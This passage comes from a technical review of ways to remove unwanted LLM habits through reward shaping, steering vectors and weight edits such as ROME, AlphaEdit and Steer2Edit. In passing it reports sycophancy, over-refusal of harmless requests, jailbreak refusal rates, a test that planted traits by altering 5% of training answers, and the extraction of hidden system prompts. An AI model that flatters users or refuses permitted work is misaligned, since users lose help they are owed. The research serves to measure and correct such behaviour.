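where π*(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. Suppose that s(x,y) measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, for example through a probe or a feature. Replacing r with r − λs multiplies each answer's probability by exp(−λs/β), before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Answers with more of the behaviour lose more probability, and λ sets how much.

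In a controlled test, Bhalla and colleagues changed the answers to 5% of the training prompts to teach a model unwanted traits, such as mentioning goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in half of its answers on one set of tasks, and the four interventions could largely prevent this. The test was easier than OpenAI's goblin problem because the researchers had added the trait themselves and knew what to look for.

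Habits that came with the real dataset were harder to correct. Reward shaping and deleting individual words from the training signal worked best against excess formatting, such as bold type and emojis. But a correction aimed at one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. Scores based on autoencoder features had less effect on other kinds of formatting, but they also removed less of the targeted kind. The feature splitting that made deletion less complete in SAEBench seems to have reduced side effects here.

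For unsafe requests, reward shaping gave the most consistent results across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It increased refusals of harmful requests, generally without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and kept much of the accuracy that DPO had added. Steering during training did worse at first. When the researchers steered towards refusal while the model learned from the preferred answers, the model became less responsive to the refusal vector, as if training had compensated for the steering. Steering on the rejected answers worked better. The prompt method gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it.

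The method largely failed on habits confined to one kind of prompt. The researchers tried to prevent four of these, including the flattery about physics. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. To prevent stories on questionable subjects, they removed the relevant examples from the preference data, but the habit still grew. They later found a much larger group of similar stories in data from the earlier supervised fine-tuning of another model, OLMo, and think the habit may start at that stage.

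General sycophancy hardly responded either. Llama was already highly sycophantic before DPO, and the preference data contained few clear examples of the behaviour. Stronger reward shaping brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before DPO, and increasing the strength further only lowered accuracy on other tasks. Playfulness was much easier to change, because the data distinguished more playful answers from less playful ones and the researchers wanted to increase it. Correcting the learning signal can stop a model from learning a behaviour from the current data, but changing a habit it learned at an earlier stage requires new examples or a change to that stage.

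## Written prompts compared with automatic steering

The triage study tested its written prompt only on a base model. Larger comparisons of prompts and steering vectors use models trained to follow instructions, and prompts do better in most of them. But in some of these comparisons a language model wrote the prompts, so the results are only indirect evidence about prompts that people write.

### How AxBench scores an intervention

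*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods make a model include a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. It used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts for each of four layers, taken from published labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers. The fine-tuned models and most of the steering vectors came from these examples. The model then answered ten general instructions per concept, and a language model judged each answer.

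The judge gives three scores of 0, 1 or 2. C measures how well the answer incorporates the concept, I how closely it relates to the instruction, and F how fluent it is. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe and the steered model produces a jumble of ingredients and the words "golden", "gate" and "bridge". The judge might give it C = 2, I = 1 and F = 0. The ordinary average would be 1, but the overall score is 0. A readable recipe that mentions the bridge only in passing might get C = 1, I = 2 and F = 2, for an overall score of 1.5. A good recipe that never mentions the bridge also scores 0, so a low overall score does not show whether a method was too weak or too destructive.

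Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for the steering methods. They used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other half to measure the result.

| Method | How it works | Average overall score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Training learns a small adjustment to the activations | 0.741 |
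| Full fine-tuning | Training adjusts all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Training adds a small set of new weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training finds one vector that both detects and adds the concept | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | Average activations with the concept minus those without it | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The direction of the feature with the matching label | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | The direction of a classifier that detects the concept | 0.098 |

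Nearly all of the prompts' lead over fine-tuning comes from the larger model. On Gemma 2 2B, prompts and LoReFT both averaged 0.71. Full fine-tuning, which the researchers tried only on this model and on 20 concepts, averaged 0.68. On Gemma 2 9B, prompts rose to 1.07 and LoReFT only to 0.77. The sparse autoencoders scored about 0.16 on both models. Larger models usually follow instructions better, which helps prompts but not vectors.

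The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting a concept, with an average AUROC of 0.940, and among the worst at adding one. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, instead of the one with the matching label. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The sycophancy probes on Gemma showed a similar gap between detection and steering.

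AxBench is limited as a test of corrections in two ways. It scores methods on how well they add a concept, whereas most corrections remove something, as the line about goblins in the Codex prompt does. It also doesn't test prompts written by people, because a language model wrote them all.

### Better labels for the features

Wu and colleagues accept that the feature labels put the sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a website where software writes the descriptions of features. These descriptions often name individual words and miss broader ideas, so steering by label can add the wrong concept.

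*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) replaced the labels with tags that people had put on posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. The software measures how often each feature of Gemma 2 9B is active in each post and finds the tags that best match this pattern. It discards tags with fewer than 50 posts, as well as features that seem to have little effect on the model's output, then keeps the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

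The full title of the paper claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. With tags from several of the forums, they came close to LoRA's AxBench score, which is well above that of the mean-difference vector, but they did not beat prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with the old Neuronpedia labels and got roughly the low scores that AxBench had reported, so the improvement probably comes from the choice and labelling of features rather than other changes to the setup. They say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept.

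The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because LoRA's score comes from the old concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen did not run it again on the new ones. LoRA might have improved with the new tags, as prompts did, probably because "baseball" is easier to write about than many automatic labels.

On the concept score, the features scored nearly as high as the prompts, so most of the gap between them must come from relevance and fluency. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of feature steering as "controlled damage". They consider it more useful in research, where it can confirm what a feature represents, than in a product. Their method also starts from the features and keeps the ones that match some tag well, whereas a developer starts from an unwanted behaviour, which may have no good feature.

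The automatic judge is another source of error. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that plainly matched the concept but received a concept score of 0. In a small trial, students tended to set some scores higher than the judge did, though the trial found no clear bias.

### Auto Steer and the same request as a prompt

Goodfire's Auto Steer lets a person describe the behaviour in plain language and leaves the choice of features to software. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, describe how it works:

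1. A person types a request, for example that the model should be funny.
2. Auto Steer generates examples that show the behaviour and examples that do not.
3. It uses Goodfire's sparse autoencoder to find the features that distinguish the two groups.
4. It optimises the activation value for each of those features.
5. It returns a short list of features and values, which the developer can apply to the model while it writes.

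Sprejer and colleagues wrote 14 requests themselves. They put each one both into Auto Steer and directly into a prompt, so the two methods started from the same wording. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B reasoned through 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU under each request. GPT-4o mini rated the behaviour and coherence of the answers on scales up to 5.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
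|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than written prompts did, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. Steering the 8B model to be educational cut its correct answers from 66.1% to 24.7%. Part of this drop came from responses that became incoherent before giving an answer in the required form, which Sprejer and colleagues counted as wrong.

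Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance. However, the prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one, and an intervention that changes so little has little chance to do harm. Some requests, such as being professional, left no room for improvement because answers to exam questions already scored 4.9 without them, but humour started at 1.0 and could have risen. A fairer comparison would strengthen the prompt or weaken Auto Steer until both changed the behaviour by the same amount, but they tested Auto Steer only at the strength that Goodfire recommended.

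### Painless Activation Steering

The method in Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, does not even need a request. It takes a set of questions with correct answers and builds a vector from the model's mistakes:

1. The model answers the training questions, and software picks out the ones it got wrong.
2. For each of these, the software writes the question twice, once with the correct answer and once with the model's answer. If the model said that London is the capital of France, one text ends in "Paris" and the other in "London".
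3. It computes the mean-difference vector from the wrong answers to the correct ones, using the activations at the last token.
4. It tries the resulting vector at different layers and strengths on a separate set of validation questions.
5. It adds the best version to the model and measures the result on new questions.

A run on 4,000 questions took about 103 seconds on average, and the vector takes up less than 10 kilobytes. People still choose the target by deciding which answers to label as correct.

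Cui and Chen tested the method on 18 tasks and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Vectors built from mistakes raised accuracy by an average of 10.1 percentage points on questions about social bias and 5.2 points on moral judgements. On the three ability tasks, which covered school science and the US law school admission test, accuracy changed by at most about three points for two of the models, and often by less than one. The third, a DeepSeek model, gained between about three and seven points on all three tasks, so the method sometimes improves ability, but not reliably. Cui and Chen point out that a vector changes only the equivalent of one constant term, while ordinary training can change nearly every weight. Such a small change may be enough to shift a preference but not to supply missing knowledge or a new way of reasoning.

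The largest reported gain, 34.8 points on truthfulness and sycophancy together, warrants more caution. One model starts at 54% on sycophancy and gains 51 points, which would bring it to 105%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The test's definition of a correct answer is also odd. In a sample question, a user introduces herself as a liberal politician and asks how much more needs to be done for equal rights. The options are "a lot" and "nothing at all", and the second counts as correct because it contradicts her, so a vector that made the model disagree with everybody would score very well.

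The same vectors also lowered MMLU scores, by an average of 21 points for those built to reduce sycophancy and 13 for those built to improve truthfulness. Much of this loss came from very high steering strengths. When Cui and Chen limited the strength to 5, the average loss over the two tasks fell to 9 points. The vectors for most of the other tasks caused a small loss.

The prompts in the comparison used ten worked examples taken from the model's mistakes rather than a written instruction. Neither method was consistently better. Adding a vector to a model that already had the examples in its prompt improved its results by a further 3.2 points on bias and 4.3 on morality, so the two can work together. It remains untested whether an instruction such as "do not agree with users merely to please them" would have done as well as the examples.

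### From the first answer to the finished task

Cai and colleagues designed RealControlBench, which they published in October 2026, to catch failures that come after the model's first reply as well. It covers five domains:

- Instruction following, where answers must meet a requirement such as using only lowercase letters.
- Tool use, where the model must call a tool, ask for missing details or recognise that no suitable tool is available.
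- Mathematical reasoning.
- Shortening the model's reasoning without making its answers worse.
- Safety awareness, where the model judges whether an action by a command-line agent is safe.

Cai and colleagues compared a prompt with five or six steering methods on each of three models. In the table, "best steering" is the highest score any of these methods reached. This favours steering because the top-scoring method differs from cell to cell.

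| Test | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, prompt | 95.6% | 90.9% | 89.9% |
| Instruction following, best steering | 39.3% | 28.0% | 34.0% |
| First tool decision, prompt | 40.5% | 41.0% | 65.7% |
| First tool decision, best steering | 42.0% | 29.2% | 46.3% |
| Follow-up success, prompt | 24.5% | 20.8% | 45.3% |
| Follow-up success, best steering | 18.3% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
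| Longer conversations with tools, prompt | 9.5% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Longer conversations with tools, best steering | 10.5% | 7.0% | 1.2% |

The prompt beat every steering method on instruction following and follow-up success on all three models. To build the vectors for instruction following, the researchers compared the model's activations on about a thousand questions with and without an added instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". They then added the vector to the model's activations on new questions that had no instruction. Steering did best on lowercase text, but no method ever made a model end its answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!". A fixed vector pushes in the same direction at every word, which suits a general change of style much better than placing a particular sentence at the end.

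Qwen3-8B made the right first decision in 42.00% of cases when steered with a method based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which activations vary most, and in 40.50% when given the prompt. Two other steering methods also did slightly better than the prompt. But PCA did worse on follow-up success, which requires a correct first decision and then a correct tool call once the user has supplied the missing information. It scored 16.25%, compared with 24.50% for the prompt. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 600 first decisions and 400 follow-ups. With those totals, PCA led by nine first decisions, which could easily be chance, but trailed by 33 follow-ups, which is much harder to attribute to chance. One possible reason for the lower follow-up score is that the vector still makes the model more likely to ask for details after the user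 has given them.

Steering had a small lead in the longer conversations, but every method failed in most of them. Steering also did better in some other domains. Prompts lowered accuracy on a standard set of maths problems by two to three points on Qwen and Gemma, while the best steering method raised it by 0.7 to 3.2 points on each of the three models. These gains did not carry over consistently to problems from other competitions. In safety awareness, the best steering method beat the prompt by one or two points on Qwen and Gemma but lost by five on Llama.

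The effect of a vector also depended on the model. On Qwen, the steering methods for shorter reasoning barely shortened it or affected accuracy. On Llama, three of them cut its length by 19% to 23%, and accuracy fell from 50.6% to between 30.6% and 33.8%. The prompt shortened Llama's reasoning by 29.6%, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%. A developer who had tested these vectors only on Qwen would have thought them harmless but useless, and could have greatly reduced accuracy by using them on Llama.

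The effects of prompts also vary between models, as the results for first tool decisions show, but they varied less in these tests of instruction following. None of the comparisons between prompts and vectors described here used a model with more than 70 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest current models.

### Side effects at equal strength of control

Comparing methods at one setting each, as in the test of Auto Steer, can't show whether a weaker setting would have avoided the damage. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, therefore measured the adjustable methods at a range of strengths. They tested 23 methods, including prompts and fine-tuning, on the two Gemma models from AxBench. For every setting, they recorded how well the model expressed a concept and how much worse it did on eleven other measures, such as fluency, general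 knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

No steering method had a stronger effect than the prompt on either model without also causing more side effects on average. Stronger steering generally did more damage. The average gives all eleven measures equal weight, so a developer who cares mostly about one of them could reach a different conclusion. Some steering methods did better than the prompt on particular abilities. Weak steering sometimes improved other measures. These gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the vector, so they seem to depend on its direction.

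One of the most effective steering methods, A-PSR, adds a learned vector at every layer and adjusts its strength from word to word. On Gemma 2 2B, it raised the concept score by 1.31 out of 2, compared with 0.96 for prompting. It also lowered the score for relevance to the user's instruction by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting. A-PSR still relies partly on prompting, because it is trained to reproduce the effect of written instructions. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote both those instructions and the tailored prompts in the comparison.

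Yang and colleagues also tried a plainer prompt, a fixed sentence in which only the name of the concept changes. This is probably closer to what a developer would write in a hurry, and it did noticeably worse:

| Method on Gemma 2 2B | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tailored by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
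| HyperSteer, which generates a vector from a description | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

With the fixed sentence, prompting no longer beats HyperSteer on concept score and beats it only slightly on relevance, although its text is still more fluent. Prompts may therefore succeed in these benchmarks partly because a language model writes them well. A person who spent time on the wording might do as well, but Yang and colleagues did not test that.

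The prompts were also more reliable in other languages. The researchers built the interventions with English examples and tested them on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The tailored prompt kept all of its improvement in the overall score, while the mean-difference vector kept 46%. The vector's damage to relevance and fluency more than doubled, which counting mentions of the concept alone would not have shown, because the vector still brought the concept into the answer about as often as in English.

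### Where steering has an advantage

A prompt has no adjustable strength like a steering vector's, and changing "try to avoid" to "never" may have too little effect or too much. Steering is therefore useful when the developer wants a stronger effect than the prompt gives and can accept some damage. However, adjusting the strength doesn't give fully smooth control. In tests by Sprejer and colleagues, behaviour scores tended to cluster at 1 and 5, so a request usually had either no effect or its full effect. Cui and Chen found that accuracy typically rose with strength, peaked at a moderate value and then fell.

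A vector also adds no text that a user could argue with, or delete as Codex users could delete the goblin ban. People have often extracted hidden system prompts from AI products. Cui and Chen argue that a vector is harder to extract as long as the company keeps the model's activations private, but they did not test this. A user could still ask a steered model to behave differently.

Steering adds only one small calculation at a chosen layer, whereas the model has to process a prompt in every conversation. Replacing a one-sentence prompt with a vector reduces computation only slightly, but the difference could matter if a vector can replace a long list of instructions or worked examples. For steering, the developer needs access to the model's activations, which customers of most commercial models do not have.

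Cui and Chen recommend switching a vector on only when the model is doing the task the vector was made for. That would avoid many of the side effects, but a person or another piece of software then has to recognise the task. A prompt can state the condition in words, as the Codex line about creatures does.

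## Editing facts and behaviours in the weights

Unlike steering, a weight edit makes the correction part of the model. Researchers developed these edits mainly for facts, because retraining a model to correct one outdated name is far too expensive. The aim is to find where the model stores the fact and calculate a small change to the weights there that corrects it without affecting anything else.

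Later work mostly builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They developed it on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is very small by current standards.

### Causal tracing

ROME treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". To find where the model recalls the object, causal tracing runs the model on the same prompt three times:

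1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". Software records all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, the software adds the same noise but puts back one clean activation, at one word and one layer. The model computes the rest as usual.

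The importance of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Restoring their output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

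### Keys, values and the update

An MLP contains two matrices. The first helps turn the incoming activations into a vector k, and the second, W, turns k into an output v = Wk. ROME treats k as a key that identifies the subject and v as a value that holds information about it. One matrix stores a great many of these pairs on top of each other, so there is no separate entry to overwrite. ROME instead looks for a new matrix that returns exactly the desired value v* for the key k*, while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. The solution is

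W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

- W and W′ are the matrix before and after the edit.
- k* is the subject's key, which the software averages over 50 short random texts that each end with the subject's name.
- v* is the new value. An optimiser searches for a vector that makes the model predict the new object, with a penalty for changing how it completes the phrase "[subject] is a".
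- C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. It describes which directions the model's keys commonly use.
- Λ is the error in the current value, v* − Wk*, divided by a number that makes the corrected value come out exactly right.

Suppose that keys and values have only two entries and that C is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The key is k* = (1, 0), the matrix currently returns Wk* = (0.2, 0.1), and the target is (1, 0). Since k*ᵀk* = 1,

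Λ = (1, 0) − (0.2, 0.1) = (0.8, −0.1)

The edited matrix now returns (1, 0) for k*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ multiplied by k*ᵀk, the overlap between the two keys. The key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6, so its output shifts by (0.48, −0.06). If that key belongs to another Seattle landmark, moving the Space Needle to Paris will push that landmark in the same direction. The matrix C reduces this problem by giving less weight to directions that many keys share, but it cannot remove every overlap.

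The added matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. Someone who has the weights may be able to detect an edit from this pattern. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify the edited layer.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, chosen so that a model could not succeed by repeating what it had already learned. After one edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 100% of the edited statements and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning also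 reached 100% on the edited statements but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

ROME edits one fact at a time, and in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's best-known landmark.

### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reproduced correctly, and used ROME to overwrite each one at nine different layers. If tracing does show where to edit, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing found the strongest effect.

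The tracing effect did not predict how well an edit would succeed. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

These figures make the point look somewhat stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to predict, and much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably came from failures at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues repeated the test with four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

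Meng and colleagues had reported a good match between tracing and editing, but they compared averages over many facts, and both averages peaked in the middle layers. Tracing may therefore identify a range of layers that suits most facts without showing which layer suits a particular one. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. A developer can skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applies ROME to moral judgements using the default layer from an editing software package.

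### Letting the edited model finish its answer

CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model's reply is unusable. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more realistic test, QAEdit, built from 19,249 questions in three standard question-answering datasets. The researchers edited models to correct their wrong answers, one edit at a time, and then asked the questions again. In Llama 2 7B, six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the errors, compared with about 96% on the usual tests. ROME corrected 58.5%.

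The usual tests help the model in four ways. They ask the question in exactly the same words as the edit, with no instructions around it. They use teacher forcing, which means the software feeds the model the correct word after each word it produces, even if the model chose a different one. They give credit for partly correct answers, and they cut off the reply at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues removed these aids in a series of experiments on Llama 3 8B. The table puts the results in order and shows how the score falls. WISE, in the last column, stores edits in an added memory module, and FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

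| Test, with each change added to those above | ROME | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the answer | 78.3% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

The last change makes the largest difference. When Yang and colleagues let an edited model keep generating text, it often gave the right answer and then added something irrelevant, contradicted itself or repeated the same name over and over. In some of these cases, the edit stored the fact but damaged the model's ability to end a sentence. That fault needs a different remedy from a failure to store the fact, though either would leave a user dissatisfied.

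### Thousands of edits

A developer who corrects facts this way will need to make many edits, and the side effects accumulate. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in sequence to each of three models. Afterwards, the models edited with ROME answered only 0.1% of the edited questions correctly. They also gave almost none of their original answers to unrelated questions, so the edits had wrecked them. The paper gives an average of 9.3% for all methods other than FT-M, but that figure includes FT-M. Without it, the paper's results average about 3%.

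FT-M did far better, with 40.5%, which is the best evidence here that a good version of fine-tuning can compete with purpose-built editing methods. However, the three models kept only 7.2%, 20.4% and 0.4% of their answers to unrelated questions. GRACE, which keeps its edits outside the original weights, left every unrelated answer unchanged but corrected only about 2% of the errors.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, offer the main reply to this problem. Earlier methods weigh the new facts against the old ones, and AlphaEdit instead permits only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of old facts. If the columns of K₀ are the keys to protect, the method calculates a projection matrix P for which

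(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

whatever the change Δ may be. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that (0.6, 0.8) is the key to protect. The edit may then respond only to the direction at right angles to it. Leaving aside a term that keeps the update small, the row (1, 0) in the edit becomes (1, −0.75). The edited key still gets its full correction, and the protected key no longer moves, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. But the key (0, 1), which the original edit did not affect, now shifts by (−0.6, 0.075). The projection has moved the side effect to a key outside the protected set. Protecting that key too would leave no room for any edit.

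Real models have thousands of dimensions, which gives them much more room, but that room is still finite. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ using 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. So many keys leave few directions unused, so they also treat directions that the keys hardly use as unused, which makes the protection approximate. For a series of edits, they add a term that penalizes disturbing earlier edits.

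The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers. ZsRE is a set of factual questions.

| Method | CounterFact: edited statements | CounterFact: paraphrases | CounterFact: similar subjects | ZsRE: edited questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% | 37.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% | 30.5% |
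| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 2.0% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% | 34.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 94.5% |

The CounterFact scores are based on comparing the probabilities of two answers, so random choice would score 50% in all three columns. ROME's scores of 64%, 61% and 49% are close to that, and its 2.0% on ZsRE confirms that little of the model's knowledge is left. AlphaEdit is clearly better, but its score on similar subjects still falls by more than 20 points.

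Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the experiment and obtained nearly the same figures for all four columns. They could not reproduce the result for a fifth measure, consistency, which compares an edited model's text with reference texts that fit the new fact. Fang and colleagues had reported that consistency rose from 24.1 to 32.4 for Llama 3, but in the repeat it was 3.6 before the edits and 3.4 afterwards. The difference in scale suggests that the two teams calculated it differently, though Suresh and Hariharan do not settle whether they did. The repeat's result could also mean that the edited model prefers the new answer but does not use it in free text, which would fit well with what Yang and colleagues found.

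Suresh and Hariharan then extended the test to 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit remained stable up to 3,000, the most Fang and colleagues had tried, and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also lowered scores on general reading and reasoning tests and, as a side effect, weakened the models' refusals. The method worked less consistently on newer model families, some of which arrange their layers differently from the models the software was written for. On Llama 3.2 1B, for instance, it reached 91.7% on edited statements, but the score on similar subjects fell from 85.1% to 60.0%.

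The table makes AlphaEdit's advantage over fine-tuning look clearer than it is. The fine-tuned model in that comparison did worse on ZsRE than the unedited model, so it was a weak baseline. Yang and colleagues tested FT-M, a stronger form of fine-tuning, but not AlphaEdit. A fair comparison would use AlphaEdit and FT-M to make the same thousands of edits, let the edited models finish their answers, and count how many answers to unrelated questions change.

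### From facts to behaviours

ROME needs a named subject to locate the edit. Sycophancy and unsafe compliance have no such subject and can appear in a conversation about anything. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a steering vector to determine which parts of the model to change and by how much.

They compute a mean-difference vector for the attention block and the MLP block of every layer. They then consider each attention head and each MLP neuron separately. Every one of these components has a weight matrix Wᵢ that writes into the model's activations, and the edit adds

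ΔWᵢ = λᵢ v̂ᵢ k̂ᵢᵀ

Here v̂ᵢ is the steering vector for that block, scaled to length 1, so the edit can change the output only along the direction of the behaviour. The vector k̂ᵢ is Wᵢᵀvᵢ, also scaled to length 1. It makes the edit strongest on inputs for which the component already writes strongly along v, whereas ordinary steering does not distinguish between inputs in this way.

The strength λᵢ depends on gᵢ, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the component's average output:

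λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

In this formula, α controls how many components stay unchanged, and a smaller ρ makes the edits larger. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, the threshold ρα is 0.16. A head with g = 0.10 is below the threshold, so it stays unchanged. A head with g = 0.30 gets a strength of 3.5, which amplifies its contribution to the behaviour. A head with g = −0.20 gets a strength of −1, which weakens its opposition to the behaviour. The calculation takes one step and needs no training.

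Sun and colleagues report that Steer2Edit beat the best of three steering methods by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning, when performance on other tasks was matched. These figures therefore compare the edit with steering strong enough to have done similar damage to that performance. The comparison with the unedited model looks different. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of jailbreak attempts the model refused, and the second is its average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. The steering column shows a setting that kept most of the accuracy.

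| Model | Unedited | Steering | Steer2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.9% / 35.5% | 77.2% / 30.2% | 88.2% / 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.6% / 51.8% | 78.9% / 48.1% | 97.0% / 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.9% / 76.6% | 85.4% / 76.0% | 98.2% / 76.0% |

The edit barely reduced Qwen's accuracy, but it lowered the 70B model's accuracy by 16 points and its score on school mathematics from 48.3% to 26.9%. Few developers would accept that loss in a general assistant, even for a 97% refusal rate. The steering result for Llama 2 7B comes from a more selective method that Sun and colleagues tested separately, and it narrows the edit's lead in refusals to 11 points.

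The best evidence that the edit is selective comes from a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama 2 7B wrongly refused 60.1% of them before the edit and 66.4% after it. The edit blocked 88.1% of the jailbreaks, while steering that caused about as many wrong refusals (65.8%) blocked only 60.5%.

The results for reasoning are less convincing. Sun and colleagues describe accuracy after the edit as comparable. On Qwen3 4B, the edited model used an average of 3,467 tokens of reasoning and got 79.0% of answers right, but a variant that differed only in k̂ᵢ used 5,351 tokens and got 88.0% right. On the hardest questions, in graduate-level science, the edited model got 44.4% right and the variant 67.5%. The shorter reasoning seems to have left out steps the model needed.

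Sun and colleagues also tried using AlphaEdit to change behaviour, but refusals of jailbreaks rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%. They take this as a sign that the projection is too restrictive. Their version changed only one MLP layer, though, while Steer2Edit could change heads and neurons throughout the model, so the number of layers may explain the difference. Their comparison with fine-tuning is also weak. They fine-tuned only on examples of the desired behaviour, which for safety meant refusals, and found that the model then refused too much. The steering vector also used helpful answers, and fine-tuning on both would have been a much stronger baseline.

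Five variants of Steer2Edit test the formula for the edit, and most of them do worse. None replaces the steering vector with a random one as a control.

Sun and colleagues edited one type of component at a time and concluded that safety and truthfulness reside in a few attention heads, and the length of reasoning in many MLP neurons. But Hase and colleagues showed that an edit can succeed where tracing finds little of the relevant information. Sun and colleagues' results are therefore a useful guide to where an edit will work, but weaker evidence of where the behaviour originates.

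### What people still choose

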